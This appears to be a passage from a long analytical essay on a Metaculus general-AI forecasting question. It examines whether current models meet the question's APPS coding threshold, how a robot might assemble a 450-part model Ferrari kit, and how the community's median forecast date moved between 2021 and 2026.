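Like the exam requirement, the coding requirement uses a public dataset that a computer can mark, but there seems to be no published score for any current leading model. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, gathered 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practice and compete, including Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis and Codeforces. Half are for training models and half for testing them. Each problem is a description in ordinary English, on average 293 words long, and the system has to answer with a working Python program. The problems have three levels:

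- Introductory problems (1,000 in the test half) suit a programmer with a year or two of experience. One example is counting the vowels in a piece of text.
- Interview problems (3,000 in the test half) resemble the questions that companies ask in technical job interviews. They need a less obvious method, and often involve structures such as trees or networks.
- Competition problems (1,000 in the test half) match the hardest contests for high school and college students.

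Each website rates difficulty in its own way, so Hendrycks and colleagues converted the ratings to a common scale. A Kattis problem rated between 3 and 5, for instance, counts as interview level. The general AI question doesn't specify whether a system must be tested on all 5,000 interview problems or only the 3,000 in the test half, but researchers normally report results on the test half.

### How a program passes

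In one APPS problem, the program receives a string of digits and must count the substrings that form an even number. For 1234 the answer is six: 2, 12, 4, 34, 234 and 1234. The checker runs the program on a set of inputs and compares its output with the stored answers. Problems in the test half have an average of about 21 test cases.

Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every test case. Suppose a system attempts ten problems with 20 test cases each. Six of its programs pass all 20, and the other four pass 19, each failing on some unusual input. The system has passed 98% of the test cases, but its strict accuracy is 60%.

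Hendrycks and colleagues reported both figures because early models almost never solved a whole problem. The larger of their two GPT-2 models passed 9.1% of interview-level test cases but had a strict accuracy of 0.7%. The average is easy to inflate, since a program that always prints "YES" may pass half the test cases of a yes-or-no problem. Some researchers still use the average. *ReST-RL* (2025) reports strict results on its other coding tests but the average share of test cases passed on APPS, so its APPS score is weak evidence of whether a model meets the 90% threshold.

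The general AI question also requires top-1 accuracy, which means the system gets one answer per problem. Under top-5 accuracy it would get five, and the problem would count as solved if any of them passed. A model that succeeds 40% of the time on each independent try solves a problem at least once in five tries about 92% of the time, because the chance of five failures in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. That model would meet a 90% threshold for top-5 accuracy but fall 50 points short of the question's 90% threshold for top-1 accuracy.

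Extra tries help less than they would if all problems were equally hard, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same hard problems. In *Top Pass* (2024), DeepSeek-Coder solved 17.3% of APPS problems with one try and 30.7% with five. If every try had a 17.3% chance of success on every problem, it would have solved 61% with five.

The rule is less clear about a system that writes many drafts, runs them on the examples printed in the problem, and submits the one that does best. It arguably complies, because it submits only one program and never sees the hidden test cases. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's Codex solved 0.14% of interview problems with a single draft, but 2.64% when it could pick one answer from 1,000 drafts.

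### Published scores from 2021 to 2024

GPT-3 solved three of the 5,000 test problems in 2021, one of them at interview level. More than half of its programs for the introductory problems contained syntax errors and could not run. Scores rose slowly at first, then quickly with GPT-4. The table gives strict accuracy on interview problems. The Magicoder result comes from *Magicoder* (2023) and the GPT-4 result from *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey.

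| Year | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 | 0.03% | One try |
| 2021 | GPT-2, larger version | 0.70% | One try, after training on APPS |
| 2021 | Codex | 2.64% | One answer picked from 1,000 drafts |
| 2022 | AlphaCode, small version | 9.66% | Five answers picked from 50,000 drafts |
| 2023 | Magicoder, best version | 11.7% | One try, on 180 problems |
| 2023 | GPT-4 with CodeChain | 55.0% | A method for writing code in modules |
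| 2024 | GPT-4o with LPW | 65.2% | One answer after planning and debugging |

The last row shows the highest interview-level score with an identifiable paper, which also leads the archived leaderboard in Papers With Code 2's *Code Generation on APPS*. Lei, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Planning-Driven Programming*, obtained it in November 2024 with a procedure called LPW. GPT-4o first wrote a plan in English and checked it by working through the problem's printed examples without running any code. It then wrote the program, ran it on the same examples and used any failure to find the bug, for up to 12 rounds. Only the finished program was run on the hidden test cases.

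Lei and colleagues used only 139 APPS problems across the three levels. Their percentages are consistent with 46 interview problems, of which GPT-4o solved 30. Allowing for the margin of error, its success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 77%. Their version of APPS also had only about five hidden test cases per problem, which makes it easier for a faulty program to pass. Even on the introductory problems, LPW scored 87.2%, below 90%.

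Small samples are common because running the whole test set used to be expensive. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) gives cost as the reason for testing 300 problems instead of 5,000.

### Why there is no current score

Laboratories have largely stopped reporting APPS scores and now use newer tests. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) counts 56 uses of LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent contest problems, and 57 of SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software. Codesota's *APPS* leaderboard had scores for only three models in June 2026, all measured by top-5 accuracy.

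Higher numbers exist, but they are hard to interpret. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a one-try score of 91.2% for "APPS" without naming the paper or the difficulty level. Its best score for "APPS Interview" is 2.64%, the figure for Codex from 2021. It also lists a "pass rate" of 68.3% from January 2026 for a small model trained on coding, without defining the metric. Any of these scores could come from a selected subset or count test cases instead of whole problems.

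Metaculus has had trouble finding scores too. A Metaculus question from August 2022 asked for the best one-try result on the easiest level in each year from 2022 to 2025. The site settled one year at 7.08% and another at 54.5%. The question was still unresolved in June 2026, more than five months after the scheduled date.

### Evidence from harder tests

Today's systems do well on problems harder than those at interview level. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The system faced the same hidden test cases and time and memory limits as the students. Hendrycks and colleagues class problems of this kind as competition level, one step above the interview level used in the general AI question.

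However, contests let participants try again after a wrong answer, usually with a penalty, so they don't measure top-1 accuracy. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for high school students, allows 50 submissions per problem. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) used all 50, chosen from 5,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) also describes five rounds of ten submissions, in which the model used the results of each round to write better programs in the next. A model could win a gold medal this way and still score much lower on its first answers.

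LiveCodeBench gives better evidence on that point. In January 2026, Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B* reported a one-try score of 67.87% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, after four days of additional training. GPT-4o had scored 45.7% with one try on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems, and 59.3% with all of LPW's planning and debugging. It scored similarly on APPS, with 41.7% and 62.6% across the three levels, so the two tests seem to have been about equally hard for it. The comparison between the two models is rough because their LiveCodeBench problems come from different months. Still, a small model from early 2026 could probably match the record APPS result without any debugging, and the leading models are far stronger.

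*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) also supports this conclusion. It tested models on 36 LeetCode problems from contests held in May 2025 or later. LeetCode is a website for practicing job-interview questions and one of the sources of APPS. The GPT-5 models did well, and came close to their best results even with reasoning effort set to "low". Models that can solve new problems of this type with so little reasoning should have little trouble with older ones whose solutions have been online for years.

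Judging by these results, a current leading model would probably solve more than 90% of the interview problems correctly at the first attempt. Whether it would score 90% on APPS also depends on the test cases.

### Faulty and missing test cases

The tests in APPS often accept wrong programs. Li and colleagues took 50 APPS problems that a small version of AlphaCode had apparently solved and read one of its programs for each. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow. The model had written 10,000 programs per problem, though, which gave it many chances to get past weak tests. The share of accepted programs that are wrong would probably be much lower for a strong model that submits one program.

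Hendrycks and colleagues had looked for the same fault and considered it minor. They checked problems with only two or three test cases, which make up about a third of the test half of the dataset. Their model GPT-Neo appeared to solve 12 of the problems with two test cases but had solved only four. The other eight, two-thirds of the apparent successes, were false passes. Hendrycks and colleagues put the error rate below 1% because they divided those eight by nearly all 890 problems with two test cases, including the hundreds that the model had failed. When the answer is always "YES" or "NO", a program that guesses at random passes two test cases a quarter of the time.

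Missing test cases also let slow programs pass. Codeforces truncates test cases longer than about 400 characters, so people who copy problems from the site tend to miss the largest inputs. GPT-2's program for the even-substring problem examined every substring in turn and passed all 18 test cases. On a string of 60,000 digits, it would have had to examine 1.8 billion substrings. A good programmer would instead add up the positions of the even digits, which for 1234 gives 2 + 4 = 6.

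These faults make a score of 90% easier to reach. For example, if a system correctly solves 88% of the problems and the test cases fail to catch one in six of its incorrect programs, it scores 90%.

Faults that cause correct programs to fail are more serious for a strong system. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed there were none, since the test cases came from websites with many users. But copying and reformatting problems can introduce errors. *Dr. Boot*, a 2025 work on program repair, found printed examples in APPS that no program could pass. In the case it describes, a program could still pass the hidden test case, so the fault would have misled a system debugging its program but not necessarily lowered its score.

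Some problems also have several right answers. Li and colleagues discuss one from outside APPS, which asks for two numbers that leave the same remainder when they divide a given prime. For 17, the pairs (2, 4) and (2, 16) are both correct. A checker that stores only one pair would reject a program that prints the other.

A correct program can also fail by exceeding the time limit. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that Codex often found a correct solution that ran too slowly to pass. Python is slower than the languages that many contestants use. Researchers have set different limits, such as three or four seconds per test case, but the general AI question doesn't set one.

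Nobody appears to have published the share of interview problems that a correct program would fail because of faulty test cases. If it were 5%, a system would have to solve 94.7% of the sound problems to score 90% overall. If it were more than 10%, even a perfect programmer would score below 90%, unless some of its answers happened to match the faulty test cases. Researchers could check most problems, but not all, by running the human solutions that come with the dataset. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) dropped 1,235 of the 5,000 test problems because they had no test cases or no solutions. Most of these probably lack solutions, since Hendrycks and colleagues say that every test problem has several test cases.

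### Probably met, but unmeasured

The coding requirement is probably met, although no published score confirms it. The best documented result is 25 points below the threshold, but it comes from a model released in May 2024 and a sample of about 46 problems. Current systems are much better at programming, and the general AI question doesn't exclude models that saw the APPS solutions in training. The main doubt is whether faulty test cases make a score of 90% impossible, or so hard to reach that even a very strong system would fall short.

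A laboratory could settle the matter by running its newest model on the 3,000 problems and publishing the result. It has little commercial reason to test on a dataset from 2021, but doing so would cost far less than a robot demonstration or a two-hour Turing test.

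## Assembling a model Ferrari with a robot

Software alone could meet the other three requirements, but assembling the model Ferrari requires a robot. Metaculus says the system must have "general robotic capabilities" and, once equipped with actuators (a robot's motors and other moving parts), assemble the car "autonomously" and "satisfactorily". It has to do this only once, and a sufficiently similar demonstration would also count.

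"Autonomously" rules out a person steering the robot by remote control. It is less clear whether someone may pick up a screw the robot has dropped. The requirement sets no time limit, and it doesn't stop a developer from training the robot on the same kit beforehand. It also leaves "satisfactorily" undefined. The work of an ordinary hobbyist, which isn't perfect, would be a fair standard. In *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, the hobbyist spirot (2021) reported that the suspension screws needed a lot of force and some heat, and that the joints were still slightly loose afterward, but he was pleased with the finished car.

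### The kit

DeAgostini released a kit of the car in 2014, sold in installments, according to *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the scale-model database Scalemates. Centauria and Agora Models have sold versions too. Agora Models' *1979 Ferrari 312 T4* describes a model that is 55 centimeters long, weighs 2.65 kilograms and has about 450 parts. The body and chassis are die-cast metal, and the smaller details are ABS, a hard plastic. The parts come painted.

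Agora divides the build into 112 stages, which it describes in 12 illustrated guides. Eleven of the guides together contain 664 numbered steps, so the whole build has about 730. In a few steps the builder only looks at something, while others involve many movements. In one step she presses six intake trumpets onto the engine in order of height, and in another she routes a dozen spark plug leads.

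The 68 steps in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12* are mostly for optional parts (a second rear wing, rain tires and display stands), so a builder who wanted only the standard car could stop after about 650 steps. At two to five minutes per step, the full build would take a hobbyist roughly 24 to 61 hours, plus several hours for the decals to dry.

### What the builder has to be able to do

Even choosing the right screw is difficult. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* lists 16 types, and three more appear in the last guide. Types J and N have the same length, diameter, color and round head, and differ only in the thread. J cuts its own groove in plastic, while N fits a ready-made groove in metal. A robot would have to see that difference on a screw five millimeters long, or keep track of which bag each screw came from.

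The instructions also contain mistakes, so the builder can't follow them blindly. In Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 08*, she attaches the left rear suspension with three type G screws. For the right side, the next stage calls for three type D screws, "like the left rear suspension", though type D is 0.2 millimeters thicker. That stage supplies only two type D screws, and the builder has just used one. A person would probably notice the contradiction, find the four spare type G screws from the previous stage and use those. A robot that followed the text exactly could run out of screws or damage the thread.

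Some parts need a hard push that would damage others. Agora Models tells the builder to use force when joining the two halves of the engine. If a trumpet doesn't fit, she has to widen the hole with a file or a drill bit rather than force it, because its fine mesh bends easily. In Agora's *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, she tightens the screw that holds a front wheel and then loosens it by half a turn so that the wheel can spin. She could check this by spinning the wheel, and a robot would need some similar test.

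Many steps take two hands. To secure an exhaust pipe, the builder hooks one end of a small spring over a pin, stretches the spring across the pipe and hooks the other end over a second pin. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 10* admits that this can be "a little fiddly" and suggests removing the supporting plate first. Shortly before attaching the spring, the builder has to turn the whole car over with the exhaust pipe still unsecured.

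Soft parts are harder still, since they change shape when the robot touches them. The fuel system in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 03* has 13 flexible lines. The builder checks their lengths, trims them if necessary and connects 12 of them to the injectors, following the routes shown in a drawing. Later she lays cables around the cockpit and holds them down with strips of tape she has cut three millimeters wide. The decals must soak in warm water for about half a minute before she slides them off their backing with tweezers.

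Over hundreds of steps, the robot must also remember what it has built and where it put the pieces. The builder assembles part of the fire extinguisher system in stage 37 but doesn't attach it until stage 49. She fits the brake lines in stage 39, can take them off in stage 41, and glues them in place in stage 47, according to Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 06*.

Each stage ends with a photograph of the correct result, so that the builder can find and undo her mistakes. She can remove most screws and push-fit pins, but she can't undo superglue, and trying to separate the two halves of a side panel may damage them.

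### How reliable each step must be

If any failed step ended the attempt, a robot that completed each step 99% of the time would have a 0.99⁷³⁰, or 0.07%, chance of completing 730 steps in a row. That is about one finished car in 1,500 attempts. To have an even chance of finishing, the robot would need to complete each step 99.905% of the time, which means failing about one step in 1,050.

Second tries greatly improve the robot's results. If it notices every failure and can retry each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success, a step fails permanently only once in 10,000 times, and the robot finishes 93% of its cars. But some failures can't be reversed, such as a snapped pin or glue that has set in the wrong place. The table shows how much these failures matter.

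| Success rate per try | Tries per step | Failures that ruin the build | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | All | 0.07% |
| 99.9% | 1 | All | 48% |
| 99% | Up to 2 | None, if the second try works | 93% |
| 99% | Up to 2 | One in ten | 45% |
| 95% | Up to 3 | None, if a later try works | 91% |
| 95% | Up to 3 | One in ten | 2% |

A clumsy robot can therefore do well if it is gentle and checks its work. A robot that succeeds on 95% of tries and gets three tries per step does almost as well as one that succeeds on 99% and gets two, as long as neither ever breaks anything. If one failure in ten is irreversible, the clumsy robot almost never finishes. The figures are the same if it breaks nothing but overlooks one mistake in ten, and every overlooked mistake spoils the car. In practice, many small mistakes, such as a crooked decal, would still leave the car satisfactory.

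These calculations assume that all steps are equally hard and that every try is independent, and neither is true. Pressing on a hubcap is much easier than stretching a spring over an exhaust pipe. A robot whose fingers are too thick to reach a screw will fail on the second try for the same reason as on the first. A single step that it cannot do would stop it from finishing the model, even if it did the other 729 perfectly.

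The rules require only one successful demonstration. If a robot finished the car in 45% of its attempts, a developer who bought four kits would have a 91% chance of at least one complete car. As with the Turing test, the developer wouldn't have to report the failures.

### What robots have assembled so far

In 2018 a team at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore scattered the parts of an IKEA chair around a robot, which put the chair together in about 20 minutes. The robot was not fully autonomous, as the headline of Axios' *Robot builds IKEA chair, almost autonomously* (2018) indicates. The task also involved far fewer parts than the Ferrari, and most of the chair's parts are large and rigid.

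More recent systems can work from a manual. In *Manual2Skill* (2025), a model that processes both images and text uses the pages of a furniture manual and photographs of the real parts to plan which pieces join to form each section and how the sections fit together. For each step, a second program estimates the position and angle of every part. A third program plans the movements and controls the robot's arms.

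This is close to what the Ferrari requirement describes, because the robot starts from instructions written for people. Furniture is an easier test, though, because a plan for a table can be correct without any detail about the screws, while much of the work on the Ferrari is fitting screws, pins and tubes.

*Manual2Skill++* (2025) deals with part of that problem. Its vision-language model also finds the connectors in the manual, and the system uses them to calculate how the parts must line up. For example, if two pegs must fit into two holes, only a few positions are possible. The researchers compiled a dataset of more than 20 tasks, covering IKEA furniture, toy models and industrial components.

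The dataset includes precise 3D models of the parts, with the connection points marked. The model Ferrari doesn't come with such files. A robot that needed them would be relying on more than "human-readable instructions", unless it could scan the 450 parts and mark the connection points itself. Metaculus administrators might accept a demonstration with prepared 3D models as "sufficiently similar", but the robot would not have to model the parts or work out where they connect.

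The robot must also get each part into position without hitting something else. The lower side panels of the Ferrari have to go in at a downward angle to clear the suspension. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AssemblyBench* that earlier datasets neglected both such paths and the complicated shapes of industrial parts. They created 2,789 simulated objects with illustrated manuals, and trained a model to predict how each part should move into place. Simulations like these can give a robot far more practice than real kits could. But simulated parts have no stray paint in their holes, while people building the real Ferrari kit spend some of their time filing holes that are too tight.

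Robots can also follow requests made in ordinary speech. *Robot, make me a chair* (Zewe, 2025) describes a system, developed by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, that designs an object from a spoken or written request and then builds it. When a user asked for a chair and then for panels on the seat, the robot added the panels. Because the system makes simple objects from a set of components, it is better evidence of how well AI can turn a request into a design than of how well robots can do delicate handwork.

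Factory engineers usually arrange the surroundings to suit the robot. Weber, a writer for the trade magazine *Assembly*, describes robots at the Chinese company Xiaomi's car factory that took nuts from an automatic feeder and placed them on a fixture for tightening. The feeder presents each nut predictably, and the fixture determines where it goes. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* calls current industrial robots narrow for similar reasons, citing an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

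A developer could also use feeders and fixtures for the Ferrari, since the rules don't forbid them. A screwdriver and a small vise would be reasonable, because hobbyists use them. But if engineers built a separate fixture for each of the 112 stages, they would have solved much of the assembly problem themselves, and it would be hard to call the result a general robotic capability.

None of this work shows how well a robot would do over hundreds of consecutive steps with small and flexible parts, which the Ferrari requires. AI is already good at reading the manual and working out the order of assembly, but it is much worse at handling the parts.

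Forecasters seem to agree that the handling is the obstacle. Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* had an estimate of 13 August 2030 from 19 forecasters. The page lists millimeter-scale work with several components at once as a reason for delay. The estimate is four months later than the median for the general AI question, even though building a computer ought to be easier than building the Ferrari, since it takes a person an hour or two and the parts are standardized. But the computer question requires a robot that people can buy, whereas a single laboratory prototype could build the Ferrari. With only 19 forecasters, the difference also may not mean much.

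*When will a humanoid robot be able*, a question about Lego, is stricter about preparation than the Ferrari requirement. The robot has to unbox a new set of more than 5,000 pieces, read the manual and build the whole model. The set must be previously unreleased, and the developer may not program the robot for it in advance. The Ferrari requirement has no such rule, so a robot could practice on the kit for months. The Lego set would therefore be the better test of whether a robot can learn an unfamiliar task. The Ferrari is the better test of how well it uses its hands, because Lego bricks are rigid and snap together without screws, glue or tubing.

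### Whether a language model with a robot controller would count

The general AI question requires one "unified" system, and this condition matters most for the robot task. A large language model can easily chat, answer exam questions and write code, but it is usually too slow to control a robot's fingers, because the controller must react to touch and position many times a second. Developers therefore have a good reason to use a separate program for finger control, as in the three-part design of *Manual2Skill*.

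Whether such a combination qualifies should depend on what the separate program can do. At one extreme, engineers could write a program that builds only this car and connect it to a chatbot that answers questions about the assembly. The rules clearly exclude that, because the chatbot would contribute nothing to the build and the car program would be useless for anything else.

By contrast, a single network that takes in text and camera images and produces both words and movements would satisfy almost any reading of "unified".

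The difficult case is a language model that directs a general-purpose controller. The controller might accept commands such as "hold the tube still" or "push the pin in gently", and it could cook or fold laundry as well as build model cars. This arrangement should probably count, because a controller that can handle thousands of tasks isn't one of the single-task parts that the rules are meant to exclude. The requirement also allows someone to equip the system with actuators, so it clearly permits some of the robot to come from elsewhere.

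A stricter reader could object that the language model and the controller are two systems, trained separately and perhaps sold by different companies. If the controller does all the seeing and handling, the language model does little more than give instructions and read status reports. Naming the parts during assembly is a useful test because the language model needs access to the cameras to do it. It should also be able to use what it sees. If a screw won't go in, a well-integrated system would work out whether the hole is too tight or the screw is the wrong type, and change the plan. A system that could only report "step 412 failed" would have a much weaker claim to be unified.

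Current models are excellent programmers, so a fourth possibility is for one of them to write the control software, test it on the robot and rewrite it after each mistake. The finished program might work only for the Ferrari, but the general system would have created it from the manual, as a person makes a special tool for an awkward job. Rejecting that system for lacking generality would be odd. The administrators would still have to make sure that engineers hadn't supplied most of the program.

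### Whether it will fall soon or last

The first argument for an early success is that the requirement is lenient. Epoch AI grades robots on a scale from limited laboratory results to full commercial deployment. One of the middle grades, "validated in lab", requires reasonable reliability in a controlled environment. The Ferrari requirement is easier to meet, because a robot only has to succeed once in a laboratory. It can take any amount of time, practice on identical kits and start again when it breaks something.

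The kit's design also makes assembly easier. Many of the pins are semicircular or have a small notch, so the part fits only one way around. Letters and numbers identify many of the pieces that look alike. A robot can use these features as a hobbyist does, and it can detect many mistakes because the part won't fit.

Progress has also been quick. *Manual2Skill++* appeared eight months after *Manual2Skill* and extended the method from furniture to toy models and industrial parts. On the page for its computer-building question, Metaculus lists two releases from April 2026 as reasons to expect faster progress, a steerable robot model from the company Physical Intelligence and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 from Google DeepMind. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 is also relevant to the unified clause, because Google makes some of the best language models and could combine them with it.

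Success may come late because robots learn from physical experience, which is expensive to collect. A language model can read millions of documents about model cars, but few of them record how hard to press on a plastic trumpet. Simulation helps with rigid parts, but much less with soft tubing, sticky tape and rubber that is stiffer than it should be. Spirot, who had years of experience, found the wheels the hardest part of the build because their rubber was too stiff.

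Developers also have little commercial reason to try, since a video of a robot struggling with small parts would be poor advertising. According to the background notes to the Lego question, companies often avoid complex manipulation when they demonstrate humanoid robots. They tend to choose tasks that look useful and go smoothly. A robot might therefore be able to build the car a year or more before anyone has it try.

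The second case is stronger if the system must assemble a physical model car. Of the four requirements, this is the one that published results fall furthest short of, so it will probably be the last to be demonstrated.

The Ferrari requirement need not delay the question's resolution for as long as it might seem. A developer could credibly state that its system can build the car, or the administrators could accept a similar task that a company had a commercial reason to film, such as assembling a gearbox or repairing a laptop. The most convincing evidence would be an unedited video of a robot building an unfamiliar kit of a hundred or more small parts from the printed manual, without help. The robot would show more general ability this way than by building a Ferrari it had practiced on for months.

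## How the forecast date moved from 2020 to 2026

In early 2022 the community median was beyond the middle of the century. By 22 February 2025 it was 4 April 2030. In January 2026 it was as late as November 2033, but by 6 December 2026 it was back to 15 April 2030.

The table's readings of the general AI question's forecast come from news stories, online discussions and saved copies of the question's page, so some are more exact than others. The last column gives the time from each reading to the median forecast date, to the nearest half year. A dash marks a missing figure.

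| Date of reading | Community median | Interquartile range | Forecasters | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Mid-2057 | – | – | 35 |
| 20 April 2022 | 2045 | 2032 to 2067 | – | 23 |
| July 2022 | 28 June 2036 | – | – | 14 |
| September 2022 | 30 July 2043 | – | – | 21 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | – | – | 17.5 |
| Winter 2022–23 | 13 March 2038 | – | – | 15 |
| 24 March 2023 | About 2033 | – | – | 10 |
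| Spring 2023 | October 2031 | – | – | 8.5 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | – | – | 6.5 |
| 22 February 2025 | 4 April 2030 | October 2026 to April 2038 | 1,499 | 5 |
| Early 2025 | Mid-2030 | December 2026 to March 2039 | – | 5 |
| 25 October 2025 | May 2033 | – | – | 7.5 |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | October 2028 to June 2045 | About 1,800 | 7.5 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | – | – | 8 |
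| February 2026 | April 2033 | – | – | 7 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | – | About 1,800 | 6.5 |
| 20 March 2026 | August 2032 | – | About 1,800 | 6.5 |
| April 2026 | June 2032 | – | – | 6 |
| 6 December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | – | About 1,900 | 3.5 |

Most of the change came between early 2022 and spring 2023, when the median forecast moved almost 26 years earlier. It has moved only 18 months earlier since then, despite advances in AI, so the wait until the forecast date has become much shorter mainly because time has passed.

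### What can move the median

A median forecast can move because forecasters change their minds, but also because new people join, old forecasts drop out, or somebody edits the question's rules.

Metaculus's weighting makes it hard to tell whether the date moved because forecasters changed their minds or because new ones joined. Metaculus counts only each person's latest forecast. Its published formula ranks these from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. If all 1,900 forecasts still stood in December 2026, the newest 60 or so would have half of the total weight, the newest 200 would have about 90%, and the oldest 950 would have almost none. A few dozen people can therefore move the date a long way, and the formula gives newcomers the same weight as regulars who have just revised their forecasts.

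Metaculus releases the weighted forecast together with counts of forecasters and forecasts, which give some indication of whether regulars or newcomers were more active. If people enter 200 forecasts in a month and the number of forecasters rises by 20, most of the activity came from regulars, whereas a rise of 150 would mean most came from newcomers. But the counts don't show who chose which dates, and only the individual forecasts could. The 20 newcomers might all have picked very early dates while the regulars "reaffirmed" (the site's term for entering the same forecast again).

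A median can move when forecasters withdraw, even if nobody enters a new forecast. In an example in the Metaculus guide, three people put the chance of an event at 80%, 60% and 20%, so the community median is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%.

An edit to the rules should be easier to detect. It should make the forecast for the general AI question jump but leave the forecast for the weak question unchanged, since that question has its own requirements, whereas news about AI should move both. The comparison works best when the exact date of the edit is known, but nobody seems to have recorded exact dates for the changes to the exam and coding requirements.

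### The climb to 2057

The median drifted later throughout 2021, as a 2023 plot of its history shows, and reached mid-2057 in early 2022. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported the mid-2057 figure in spring 2023 as the forecast from a year earlier.

No documented reason for the climb has been found. It was odd for forecasters to become more pessimistic while researchers kept finding that larger models trained on more data did better. One possible cause is the new wording. The exam and programming datasets were added to the rules some time after the question opened, and in 2021 no system came close to the required coding score, so a forecaster who read the new text could reasonably have chosen a later date.

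However, the weak question uses neither dataset, and its date also moved later, from about 2033 to the 2040s, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). This suggests that the two shifts had a common cause. One reader, discussing the weak question in the comments on Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), wondered whether people had lost confidence because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4. This was a guess, but a long wait for the next big model would explain why both dates moved.

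### The fall of 2022 and 2023

By 20 April 2022 the median had dropped to 2045, according to a reply to Gaensbauer (2022), who had complained in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* that people worried about AI rarely put numbers on their fears. The reply lists the general AI question separately from the weak one, so the figure clearly refers to the general question.

The drop from 2057 probably took only a few weeks. The Decoder also gave a date from "a year ago" for the weak question, October 2042, which matches that question's forecast just before it fell sharply in the second week of April 2022. If both figures come from the same day, the forecast for the general AI question fell by about 12 years between that day and 20 April. The better-known fall from 2042 to 2036 was on the weak question, though Leong and others reported it as a change in the date of "AGI".

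Astral Codex Ten, a blog that follows forecasting sites, pointed to three developments from those weeks. OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, and Google had presented a large language model called PaLM. A paper on a model called Chinchilla had argued that developers were training their models inefficiently, and that a small change would give better results for the same computing. But the blog doubted these were enough. By its count, there had been four or five equally exciting advances in the previous decade, and none had halved the expected wait.

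The blog also suggested a social explanation. Many people who forecast AI on Metaculus also read the forum Less Wrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just posted that he expected humanity to lose control of AI and die. He said little new about dates, but the post frightened people. The concern was an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others around them seem to hold it.

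New forecasters certainly played a part on the weak question. A reader of Leong's post counted 354 forecasters, up from 284 a month before. If none of the regulars had revised, the weighting formula would have given the 70 newcomers almost 90% of the weight, and they could have produced the whole fall alone. The reader asked whether this had happened, and pointed out that a newcomer to a real-money market has to bet on her opinion against everyone else's. On Metaculus, she can join because a subject is in the news, and her forecast immediately counts for more than those of people who have followed the question for years.

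There are no such counts for the general AI question that month, though the reply to Gaensbauer included a warning that recent events had brought in additional forecasters. The forecast dates for the two questions moved earlier at the same time, so the same mixture of news, alarm and new forecasters plausibly caused both shifts. A change in the rules is a less likely cause, because it would have had to affect both questions.

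The median then fluctuated for the rest of the year. It rose seven years in about two months, from 28 June 2036 at one point in July to 30 July 2043 in September, and was back to 2040 by 31 October. A Metaculus user had given an 80% chance that the date would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both happened within months. No event in AI that summer seems large enough to explain the seven-year rise, so it looks more like noise from a small number of active forecasters.

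The next fall has a more obvious trigger, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. The median was 13 March 2038 at some point in the winter of 2022–23, and *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* also gives 2038. *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put it about ten years away on 24 March 2023, and The Decoder reported October 2031 at around the same time.

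The Decoder wrote that progress in language models was "probably" the reason for the change. The timing supports this, and so does the size of the change, since GPT-4's exam and coding results were directly relevant to two of the four requirements. Still, this is a journalist's inference, and neither GPT-4 nor ChatGPT could do the physical assembly that another requirement calls for.

### A straight line to October 2025

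In 2023 someone plotted the full history of the median forecast date against the day of each forecast and fitted a straight line. On that line, the forecast date moved 5.5 years earlier with each year that passed. If that trend had continued, the forecast date would have matched the current date on 9 October 2025, and forecasters that day would have expected general AI immediately.

The result was sensitive to the data. A slightly older download had given a slope of 6.5 years per year and a meeting point in June 2025.

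Other readers noticed that the forecast history looked like an upside-down V, rising through 2021 and then dropping, rather than a straight line. One of them suggested using only the data from 2022 on, which gave a downward slope of 16 years per year. Extending that line put the arrival of general AI on October 31, 2023, which was then a few months away.

We can check the two lines against the medians people saw at the time. The original line implies a median of late 2039 for 24 March 2023, when the actual median was about 2033. It was already almost seven years off that day because the rise of 2021 had flattened it. The rerun implies 2053 for the start of 2022 and 2033 for March 2023. Both are close to the actual medians, but the rerun's prediction failed two years sooner than the original's.

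Both lines extended a one-time revision as if it would continue at the same rate. Once forecasters had taken GPT-4 into account, they had no reason to keep moving their dates that fast. If they had expected to make the date five years earlier over the coming year, they should have done so immediately. Past changes in a sensible forecast therefore can't simply be extended to predict later ones.

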